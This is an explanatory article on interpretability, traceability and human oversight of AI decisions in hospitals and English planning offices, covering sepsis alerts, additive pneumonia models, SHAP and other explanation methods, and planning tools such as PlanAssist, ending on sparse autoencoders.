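# Interpretability, oversight and traceability of AI decisions in healthcare and public planning

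## What AI does in clinics and planning offices, and what traceability means

Interpretability, oversight and traceability let people understand, control and reconstruct decisions that involve artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals and insurers now use AI to estimate a patient's risk, read scans, draft notes and review requests for treatment. In public planning, local authorities decide what people may build and where. They have begun to use AI to check applications, find the relevant policies and draft assessments. In both fields, a professional or an official decides something about another person, who can often challenge the decision. This is hard to do without knowing how the decision was made.

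### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can worsen within hours, so some hospitals run software that scans patients' electronic records for early signs.

On a general ward, for example, nurses and laboratory machines enter a patient's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood results into the record. At regular intervals, software collects the latest values, fills in any missing test results and passes everything to a model. The model outputs a number, typically the estimated probability that the patient will develop sepsis within the next few hours. When the number crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a screen. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and orders tests and antibiotics, or dismisses the alert. The patient may get early treatment, antibiotics that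 do no good, or treatment that comes too late because nobody acted.

The choice of alert threshold strongly affects how staff respond to the model. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and the model flags 16 of them along with 10% of the other 980. Staff see 114 alerts, of which 16, or about one in seven, are right. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of any condition that most patients do not have. A nurse who dismisses one of these alerts will usually be right, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a wrong dismissal was careless.

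### A home extension

A householder application asks an English council for permission to extend or alter a home. Such applications make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications that councils receive each year, according to *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, a government press release of June 2026. The release announced a prototype AI tool, since renamed PlanAssist, that Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are building for planning officers, the council staff who assess applications.

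*How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), written from inside Faculty, describes how an AI tool is meant to handle a homeowner's planning application, such as one for a two-storey rear extension. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little prompting, check the submitted details against maps of the area, summarise comments from neighbours and official consultees, and compare the proposal with national and local policies. The planning officer receives a step-by-step analysis and can click into each step to see the information behind it. The tool then recommends whether to accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it.

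The officer can amend or overrule any of this, and completes the officer's report, which assesses the application against policy and recommends or records a decision. That decision determines whether the homeowner can build, and the neighbour may end up with a wall close to a kitchen window. Designing Buildings' *National Scheme of Delegation* (2026) reports that officers, rather than committees of councillors, have decided "straightforward" applications since 31 October 2026, so no councillor reviews the officer's assessment in those cases.

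The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which is responsible for planning, describes the same prototype more cautiously. Its *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says the tool handles administrative work while the officer weighs competing considerations. This does not fit easily with Faculty's account, because a recommendation to decline already contains some view of how the considerations balance, and the officer reads it before signing anything.

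Developers can test a sepsis estimate against what happens to the patient, who either develops sepsis within days or does not, although prompt treatment can make the result unclear. In planning, no later event settles whether an extension is overbearing when seen from next door. Developers can measure how often a planning tool finds the right policy, but they can only compare its final judgement with what officers and inspectors have decided.

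### Where AI now acts

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. It includes sepsis alerts and scores for the risk that a patient will deteriorate on the ward or return to hospital after discharge. Imaging models mark suspected findings on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, or move urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's queue. Assistants based on large language models, which learn from text and produce text, draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise long records and answer clinicians' questions. Insurers use software to compare a doctor's request for treatment with the patient's coverage rules and to identify requests that need a closer look. These decisions concern payment, and the people who make them may never meet the patient.

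These systems go wrong in different ways. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) separates predictive clinical AI, such as the sepsis model, from generative clinical AI, such as a note-writing assistant. For predictive systems, Ko emphasizes a defined target and time horizon, thresholds, the number of alerts, and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change. For generative systems, the concerns are whether a reader can trace a statement to its source, whether the model has made something up, which version was running, and whether a person has verified the text before it enters the record. Most of the new planning tools raise the same concerns as generative clinical AI.

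In planning, the work starts with validation, the check that an application is complete. Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core* (November 2025) describes a tool that builds a checklist for each application, points out missing documents, suggests relevant site history and policies, and drafts letters and sections of reports. Unlike PlanAssist, it doesn't recommend approval or refusal. The pilot was to begin with about ten officers, each processing one or two householder applications a week. In early tests, the tool was at least 85% accurate on validation and policy suggestions, against a target of at least 99%, so officers still had a significant number of errors to find. By April 2026 the council was reporting practical benefits, in a statement included in MHCLG's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026). Milton Keynes tried a similar product, Valon, for three months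 in late 2025. The Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon* lists comment summaries and research into precedents among the product's functions.

PlanAssist has moved beyond its three test councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), an article by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, describes an expansion to 15 councils and a 12-month trial on live applications. In *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a Google DeepMind announcement, Larter and Thacker (2026) report a cut in assessment times of up to 58%. Urbanist Architecture points out that this figure covers the officer's hours on assessment tasks. It excludes the days an application spends waiting for consultation responses or revised drawings, so the total wait will not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

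Councils also consult the public on local plans, the documents that set policy for a whole area, and a single consultation can bring in thousands of comments. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on PlanAI, a tool that summarises them. In its first trial, the tool cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes. But redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool took some councils two to three weeks. Officers in Greenwich, who had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policy. Some early thematic reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of respondents opted out of AI summaries, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

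A government tool called Extract turns old planning documents into structured data. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) describes how it reads scanned maps and text, including handwritten notes, for three kinds of record: conservation areas, tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes without applying. For some document types, Extract takes two minutes to do work that can take an officer two hours. Officers review every output, and in about two thirds of cases they needed only minor edits. Fifty authorities were using Extract in June 2026. Its data can feed other tools, so an error in a digitised boundary can end up in assessments written years later.

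### What the terms mean

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its output. Some sepsis scores multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results, which a doctor can do by hand. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) quotes an intensive-care clinician who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are." But a large language model has billions of weights, and someone who could see them all still could not follow how they produced a sentence about overlooking.

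For models like that, developers offer a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of an output produced by a separate method or by the model itself. A doctor might see a list of the measurements that raised the score most, and a planner might see a paragraph of reasoning beside a suggested policy. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation matches what produced the output. Bakumenko and colleagues describe testing it by removing or masking the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If the score barely changes, those inputs did not drive it, even if the list looked sensible to a doctor.

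*Transparency* means disclosure of what a system is, what data it uses, how it was tested and where it is in use. The Leeds account, for example, names the supplier, the models, the data and the early test results. A resident won't learn from it why the council refused a particular extension. That requires *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how one decision was reached, from the inputs to the final human or automated act. Traceability depends on a *decision record*, or audit trail, which stores the inputs, model version, sources, output, human action and reasons.

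Even a system that is easy to understand can be impossible to trace. The ward might use the simple weighted sum, with software that overwrites each score with the next one. If a patient died and the family asked whether there was a warning at two in the morning, everyone would know the formula, but nobody could say which values went into it at that hour. Recalculating the score may mislead, because some record systems file a blood result under the time the nurse drew the blood, and the result may not have arrived until an hour and a half later. The reconstructed score would then include information that nobody on the ward had at the time.

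A decision can also be traceable when the model behind it is not interpretable. The Leeds tool logs what the software supplied and what the officer kept, but it runs on commercial language models whose workings the council cannot read. An investigator could establish that the tool suggested a policy on overlooking and that the officer deleted it, but could only infer why the model suggested it. For many disputes this may be enough. Urbanist Architecture gives the example of an upper-floor window that appears in an early drawing but not in the revised one. If the assessment still lists the window as a problem, a record of which drawing the tool used will reveal the mistake without anyone having to understand the model.

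Even a complete log may not show an error made before the log begins. Suppose a conservation-area boundary is digitised a few metres off, leaving a house outside it. The assessment then omits the conservation policy, even though every logged step is correct given the data. Finding the error requires *provenance*, the documented origin and history of data, a model or an output. In this case, it leads back to the scanned map.

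*Auditability* means that an outsider can check a system's behaviour against a standard. It does not require a readable model. An auditor with suitable access could run the records of 10,000 past patients through a sepsis model without seeing its inner workings, then compare its alerts with the patients' outcomes, separately for men and women or for each hospital. The audit might show that the model misses sepsis more often in one group, without showing why.

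*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let a person review, correct, override or stop an AI system. Both examples formally include it, since the nurse can dismiss the alert and the officer can rewrite the draft. Its value depends on which errors the person can notice. The officer can check a misquoted policy against the original, but a constraint the draft omits is much harder to catch, as Urbanist Architecture observes, because the report looks complete without it.

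None of these properties determines who must answer for the result. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) treat accountability as an obligation to answer for one's actions and their consequences. They argue that explanations can help people meet that obligation but cannot meet it for them. This seems right for planning too, because a clear explanation of a bad planning refusal does not establish whether the officer, the council or the supplier should put it right.

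### Who needs to know what

The people around a decision need different things from it, and a display that suits a nurse may be useless to a judge.

| Decision | Who | What they need to know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Patient | Whether software played a part, and why treatment came when it did | Disclosure by the hospital and a plain account from the clinician |
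| | Clinician | Which measurements raised the score, how certain it is, and for which patients it is unreliable | A readable model or a faithful explanation, with test results by patient group |
| | Hospital | How many alerts are right, how many cases the model misses, and whether this is changing | Stored scores that staff can match with outcomes |
| | Regulator | Whether the model is safe for its stated use, and on whom the developer tested it | Technical documents, trial results and reports of harm |
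| | Court | What staff could see at the time, what they did and why | The decision record, with times and model version |
| Home extension | Applicant | Which policy the proposal failed, and what change might cure it | The officer's report and the decision notice |
| | Neighbour | Whether the officer took account of the objection itself or only a summary of it | The original comment, with a link to the passage that deals with it |
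| | Officer | What each statement in the draft rests on, and what the draft leaves out | Links to policies and current drawings, and the officer's own knowledge of the site |
| | Appeal inspector | Whether the proposal is acceptable on its planning merits | The drawings, the policies and both sides' arguments |
| | Court | Whether the council reached its decision lawfully | The officer's report and the record of what the officer considered |

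In England, a planning inspector deciding an appeal considers the merits afresh, so the log from the council's AI tool may matter little at that stage. The log could matter a good deal in court, because a judge reviews how the council made its decision rather than the decision's merits.

There are five competing views on what to require of these systems. The first is that people should be able to understand models for high-stakes decisions directly. The second is that opaque models are acceptable if someone can explain their outputs afterwards. The third is that tested results matter more than any explanation. The fourth is that every decision should leave a record from which others can reconstruct it, and the fifth is that a named professional should decide and answer for the outcome. Supporters of these views disagree about whether explanations describe what the model did, whether clinicians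 and planning officers catch wrong advice, whether records and audits have exposed faults in practice, and what the law requires.

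## The view that high-stakes models should be readable in themselves

If doctors can read a model directly, nobody has to produce a separate explanation of it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build directly readable models wherever the output can seriously affect someone's life. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often try to explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it.

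According to Rudin, explanations of this kind "must be wrong" some of the time. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, a hospital could use the simple model instead. A simple model that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients gives a false account of its decisions for the other 10%, and the doctor usually can't tell which patients those are.

Even if an imitation matched all of the original model's predictions, it might not show how that model works. Most American models that predict rearrest use age and criminal record but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could reproduce many of the same predictions. Its explanation for a defendant's high prediction would then be that the defendant is Black, which is not how the original model works. Rudin prefers to call these imitations summaries of a model's predictions.

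Readable models also make it easier to use information that the model lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient stopped taking a medicine yesterday can adjust the predicted risk sensibly only after checking whether the model already accounts for this. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

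### Adding up a patient's risk

An additive model gives each measurement its own contribution and adds the contributions together:

log-odds = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here x1 might be the patient's age and x2 the breathing rate. The baseline, b0, is the same for everyone. Developers can print each f as a graph, so a doctor can find the patient's age along the bottom and read off how much it adds to or subtracts from the total. The total is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

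Take a 55-year-old with pneumonia and a history of asthma. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Term | This patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same for everyone | −2.2 |
| Age | 55 | −0.2 |
| Breathing rate | 34 breaths a minute | +0.3 |
| Blood urea | Raised | +0.2 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.3 |
| Total | | −2.2 |

The predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10%. A doctor checking this sum would probably question the asthma row, because asthma should not lower the risk of dying from pneumonia.

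*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the same result in a real project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but a separate method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

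The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it but could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate but simpler additive model in which each variable's effect is a straight line. This model had the asthma problem too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

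Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with flexible curves on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from that project. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete or redraw such a term, and because each curve averages zero across the training patients, deleting one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall. In the illustrative sum, deleting the asthma term raises the patient's risk from 10% to 13%, and changing it from −0.3 to +0.3 raises the risk to 17%. If the hospital admits everyone above 12%, it would admit this patient after either change.

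Scoring systems simplify the sum further by using whole-number points, usually for yes-or-no questions. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand, but choosing good questions and points is difficult, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months on a single system. Algorithms can now search for the best system by minimising the model's error plus a penalty, λ, for each question. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, a λ of 0.01 means that a question is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

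Making a model readable makes it somewhat coarser. Rudin reproduces a five-question score for reoffending in which being 40 or older takes off one point. A single point cuts the predicted odds by almost two thirds, so turning 40 can change a person's result considerably. In the pneumonia study, replacing exact measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts also made the additive model slightly less accurate.

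### Planning rules written as code

The nearest planning equivalent is *rules as code*, which means writing laws or policies as instructions a computer can carry out. The rules come from legislation, so developers do not need to estimate weights from past decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how officials in New South Wales turned a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020, and how the state's fair-trading agency built a compliance tool on that code.

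English councils use PlanX, which Open Systems Lab's *What is Plan✕* describes as a way for planning authorities to build services as flowcharts. One service helps homeowners find out whether they need planning permission. In MHCLG Digital's *Transforming planning with PlanX and new funding* (2026), a council reports that this allowed it to close its duty planner service. The same post announces funding for 23 more authorities to try PlanX for a year.

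Many small extensions need no planning application because they are *permitted development*, work for which national rules give permission in advance. The limits for extensions are in Class A of Part 1 of Schedule 2 to the Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015, and they are well suited to being written as computer code.

Suppose the owner of a semi-detached house wants a single-storey rear extension 5 metres deep, 5 metres wide and 3.5 metres high. Its eaves would be 2.8 metres high, and it would stand 1 metre from the neighbour's boundary. The house has no earlier extension and is not in a conservation area or on other protected land.

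| Clause | Limit | This extension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1(b) | Extensions and outbuildings cover at most 50% of the plot, leaving out the original house | 25 m² plus a 10 m² shed, out of 180 m² | Within limit (19%) |
| A.1(c) | No higher than the existing roof | 3.5 m against 8 m | Within limit |
| A.1(d) | Eaves no higher than the existing eaves | 2.8 m against 5 m | Within limit |
| A.1(e) | Not beyond the principal elevation, usually the front, or a side wall that fronts a highway | At the rear | Within limit |
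| A.1(f) | Single storey: at most 3 m deep (4 m if detached) and 4 m high | 5 m deep | Over the limit, so A.1(g) must apply |
| A.1(g) | Off protected land: at most 6 m deep (8 m if detached) and 4 m high | 5 m deep, 3.5 m high | Within limit, with extra conditions |
| A.1(i) | Eaves at most 3 m high if within 2 m of a boundary | 2.8 m | Within limit |
| A.1(ja) | Count any earlier extension that the new one joins | None | Within limit |

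The remaining clauses of A.1 do not rule out the extension. They cover houses created under certain other permissions, extensions that have more than one storey or go beyond a side wall, and additions such as balconies, chimneys and changes to the main roof.

Each result is listed with its clause, so the owner can check the answer and see what would change it. If the house were in a conservation area, the 3-metre limit in A.1(f) would apply instead of A.1(g), and the owner would need to apply for planning permission. Joining the new extension to an earlier 2-metre one would bring the total depth to 7 metres, which also exceeds the limit. A two-storey version would fail A.1(h), which allows only 3 metres.

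These limits still apply in late 2026. The year's amendment, in force since 27 August, concerns household solar panels, according to *So much for the “Silly Season”* (2026), an update from the law firm Birketts. Ministers consulted in February 2024 on allowing wider and taller extensions, and HomeOwners Alliance's *Permitted development explained* still lists this as a possible change.

But the owner in the example cannot start building yet. Under A.4, the council must tell the neighbours and give them at least 21 days to object. If any of them objects, the council must assess the effect on the *amenity* (roughly, how pleasant a place is to live in) of all adjoining properties. Elsewhere the Order mentions overlooking, privacy and loss of light as part of amenity, but it sets no numerical limits. A.3 also requires materials "of a similar appearance" to those of the existing house, which someone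 has to judge by eye.

Some clauses that look like measurements also need judgement. On a corner plot, two walls may both look like the front of the house, and MHCLG's *Permitted development rights for householders* acknowledges that someone will have to judge which is the principal elevation. Whether a side wall fronts a highway depends partly on whether the distance to the road is "substantial". If a flowchart leaves these questions to the homeowner, the homeowner's opinion settles a legal point. Epsom and Ewell Borough Council's *Find out if you need planning permission* tells users that the results depend on their answers and are not an official decision.

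Planning rules are harder still to code when an extension needs a full application and the officer must assess its effect on the character of the street or the harm to a neighbour. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) observes that rules as code suits legislation with a mathematical structure. A council could replace "overbearing" with a maximum height and a minimum distance, but that would be a new policy. Two extensions of the same size can affect their neighbours very differently, depending on the slope of the land and where the windows are.

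*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to convert Australian apartment design standards into structured rules. The developers had to handle cross-references, tables and spatial requirements that the text only implies. Nobody can read the language model, but a planner can compare each rule with the original wording before anyone relies on it. This seems a sensible use of an opaque model, provided that someone does check the rules. A missed exception would affect every later building to which the rule applied.

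### Are readable models as accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. The claim is strongest for structured data, which consists of tables of meaningful measurements such as ages and blood results. Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

The results from Caruana and colleagues support part of this, because good readable models could match the opaque ones, though the simplest could fall well behind. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their best additive model scored 0.858, against 0.849 for the best opaque one. In a second test, on hospital readmissions, the scores were 0.7833 and 0.7835. Logistic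 regression, the simplest readable model, scored 0.843 on pneumonia and 0.752 on readmissions. In the 1990s project, it had scored 0.77 on one dataset, against 0.86 for a neural network.

These comparisons are more than a decade old, and the opaque models in the 2015 tests were collections of decision trees. The comparisons can't show how an additive model would compare with the large neural networks that developers now train on measurements and clinical notes together.

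Models become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues displayed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. A doctor can still look up every term's contribution for one patient, and the list will be faithful to the model's calculation. But people are much less likely to find a misleading term, like the one for asthma, among thousands.

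Readable models are harder to build for notes and scans, because single words and pixels mean little by themselves. For systems that use both notes and vital signs, Bakumenko and colleagues suggest giving each its own model and combining the outputs with visible weights. A doctor could then see that the notes contributed most to a high score, although the model that processed them might remain opaque.

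Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, and proposes networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. A network for identifying birds, for example, might match a bird's head and throat with those of a known species and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The matches are part of the calculation, which is an advantage over a heat map drawn afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that it had matched two patches of lung without knowing whether the match depended on disease or on the type of scanner.

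Rudin's side has a theoretical reply to doubts about accuracy. When data are limited, many different models usually perform almost equally well. These models form the *Rashomon set*, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. This helps to explain the results on hospital records, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate, readable model exists, and finding one may take a lot of computing. The argument is weaker for tasks where only a few kinds of model do well.

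There is also a practical reply, which I find more persuasive for hospital records than the theoretical one.

People who can read a model notice problems in the data and fix them, which makes the next version better. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. An odd shape in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal readings as zero.

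Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) leave room for a trade-off in *Transparent AI*, a more recent white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, which recommends readable models "whenever performance requirements allow". They imagine an unexplained diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and a doctor who can explain every decision but is wrong 15% of the time, and suggest that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. Choosing the doctor, though, would mean 13 more wrong diagnoses for every 100 patients.

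Rudin's proposed rule would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well, so it would not force a choice between accuracy and readability. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hospital considering a sepsis model could then see how many more missed cases or false alerts to expect from a readable one. But a supplier who profits from a secret model has little reason to build a strong readable competitor, so someone independent would need to build or check it.

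### Bad targets and bad data

A model can also be accurate on test data and still be unsafe for deciding treatment. The pneumonia model's asthma term made its predictions more accurate on the test patients, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care as their counterparts in the training data. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

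Reading the model reveals the suspicious term, but people still need medical knowledge to recognise it and work out the cause. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but said this needed further investigation. A bad target can be harder to spot, because every term may look reasonable. For example, a model that predicts the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need can underestimate the needs of people who receive less care, as one American risk score did for Black patients.

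Planning code has the same weakness. If a conservation-area boundary were misdrawn, as in the earlier example, the permission checker would apply the 6-metre limit in A.1(g) instead of the correct 3 metres, however readable its rules were.

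## The view that opaque models can be explained after the fact

Readable models do well on tables of measurements, but the most capable systems for scans and free text are large neural networks that nobody can read. Supporters of post-hoc explanation would rather use these systems with a partial explanation of their outputs than give them up. A doctor who sees from such an explanation that a score rests mainly on one blood result can repeat the test, and a developer who sees that an imaging model responds to a hospital's label in the corner of the film can crop out the label and retrain the model.

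Arguments for transparency in medicine usually concern what hospitals owe to patients. In *Critical Engagement* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026 volume), Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue that transparency also helps practitioners to think. In one of their examples, a doctor favours treatment X, but a model recommends treatment Y, with an explanation showing that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation. The doctor looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the link with ethnicity had been a mistake, the explanation would have helped her to reject the advice. With an opaque model that usually outperforms her, she would have to either keep to her own judgement, which is probably wrong, or abandon it without knowing why.

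Lim and colleagues count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they leave open whether this is possible for the most accurate models. They also accept that a hospital must weigh transparency against accuracy, and that transparency may matter less in an emergency, when nobody has time to think an explanation through.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

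SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's score and some starting score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the credit for input i as:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

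The model has d inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The first bracket weights the groups so that φi is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

This is the only formula that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, an input that never changes the output gets none, and when two models are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

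A hypothetical sepsis model has two yes-or-no inputs: a fast heart rate and raised lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It gives a risk of 5% with neither sign, 15% with a fast heart rate alone, 25% with raised lactate alone and 55% with both. The patient in this example has both.

Suppose a missing input counts as normal. Heart rate raises the risk by 10 points if it is included first (from 5% to 15%) and by 30 if it is included second (from 25% to 55%), so its credit is the average, 20. Lactate raises the risk by 20 or 40 points, so its credit is 30. Adding both credits to the starting risk of 5% gives the patient's risk of 55%.

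But the model can't accept a missing value, so the software must supply one. It could use the values of a particular comparison patient or draw values from other patients' records. Suppose 40% of the ward's patients have both signs, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fast heart rate and 10% have only raised lactate.

| How the software fills in a missing input | Starting risk | Credit for heart rate | Credit for lactate |
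|---|---|---|---|
| As normal | 5% | 20 | 30 |
| From a comparison patient with a fast heart rate and normal lactate | 15% | 0 | 40 |
| From any patient on the ward, at random | 28% | 11 | 16 |
| From patients who share the sign already known | 28% | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Every row describes the same patient and the same model, and each is calculated correctly. In the third row, half of all patients have raised lactate, so the risk given only a fast heart rate is halfway between 15% and 55%, or 35%. In the fourth row, 80% of patients with a fast heart rate also have raised lactate, so that risk is 47%. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because each compares the patient with something different. A hospital that buys software with SHAP charts therefore needs to know which comparison the charts use.

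The choice can determine whether an input the model does not use gets credit. Suppose the model ignored heart rate and gave a risk of 50% with raised lactate and 10% without it. Random draws would correctly give heart rate no credit. Draws from patients who share the known sign would give it 6 of the 20 points, because a fast heart rate makes raised lactate more likely. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), such draws can help show that a model relies on a stand-in for a characteristic it never receives, such as race. But they require a further model of how the inputs are related, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds this approach highly sensitive to sparse data. Random draws, on the other hand, can combine measurements that never occur together, and the model's output for such an impossible patient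 may mean very little.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion groups, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample. For models made of decision trees, a shortcut gives the exact credits.

### Local imitations, heat maps and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates how a model behaves on cases similar to a given one. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original record, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation.

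A simple imitation that only has to match the model near one patient partly answers Rudin's complaint that such imitations will be wrong about some patients. Someone still has to decide how wide a range around that patient it should cover. Suppose a model's risk score barely changes with temperature up to 38°C and climbs steeply above that. For a patient at 37.5°C, an imitation fitted to small changes in temperature would make temperature look irrelevant, while one fitted to changes that reach 39.5°C would give it a large weight.

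An image has too many pixels to list the influence of each one, so developers usually display a heat map over it. Grad-CAM, a common method, works on networks that pass an image through layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse maps, each marking where some pattern occurs. To explain a pneumonia score, for example, the software calculates how much the score would rise if each map became slightly stronger. It uses these amounts as weights to add up the maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result to cover the X-ray. A radiologist can then see roughly where the evidence was, but has to guess what the network found there.

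Integrated Gradients, another method, moves from a reference image to the real one in small steps and measures how the model's score responds to each pixel. A pixel's credit is its change in brightness multiplied by the average response across the steps. If the reference image is black, a pixel that is black in the X-ray gets no credit because it hasn't changed, even if it affected the model's score. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area.

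A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The software searches for the record most like the patient's that falls on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the invented sepsis model raises an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. A normal lactate level would have prevented the alert by lowering the risk to 15%, and a normal heart rate would have prevented it by lowering the risk to 25%. Both explanations are true, and the software has to select which to show. Developers also need to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming ten years younger.

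The counterfactual shows how to change the score, but doing so may not improve the patient's health. A drug that slows the heart could cancel the alert and leave the infection untreated. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar distinction for SHAP's random draws, which change the values in the computer without changing the things those values measure.

Counterfactuals may suit planning better, because an applicant can change the drawings. If a homeowner learns that the tool recommended refusal but would have recommended approval for an extension one metre less deep, they can submit a smaller design, although the planning officer may not agree with the tool.

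### Sources and written reasoning

A list of influential words rarely explains a page of generated text, so developers of language models often tie answers to sources. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software divides guidelines or planning policies into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the question into a list too, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model. The model then writes an answer citing these passages, which the reader can open.

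OncoFlow is a British tool that suggests cancer treatments. It extracts facts from the patient's record, uses national guidelines and clinical trials to match them with treatments, and shows the steps that led to each suggestion. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, discussed the tool with clinicians, developers and academics in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants wanted it to make clear which information it lacked. A patient's home circumstances or preferences may be missing from the record, and a list of sources would not reveal that.

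Source links let a reader check a statement without understanding the model. They don't show that the model relied on the cited passage, because it could have reached its answer from patterns learned in training and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

Developers can also have the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, a method known as *chain of thought*. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so these steps can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer also depends on the original question and on calculations inside the network that never appear as words, so the written reasoning can leave out something that mattered.

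### Features inside the model

Some researchers look for those unwritten influences directly. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Single numbers in h seldom have a clear meaning, because each contributes to many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that rewrites h as a much longer list, z, from which it can rebuild the original:

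h ≈ Wz + b

Training adjusts W and b so that the rebuilt list is close to h, while keeping almost every entry of z at zero for each piece of text. The few active entries, called *features*, tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. To test whether the model uses the feature, they strengthen it or switch it off and see whether the output changes.

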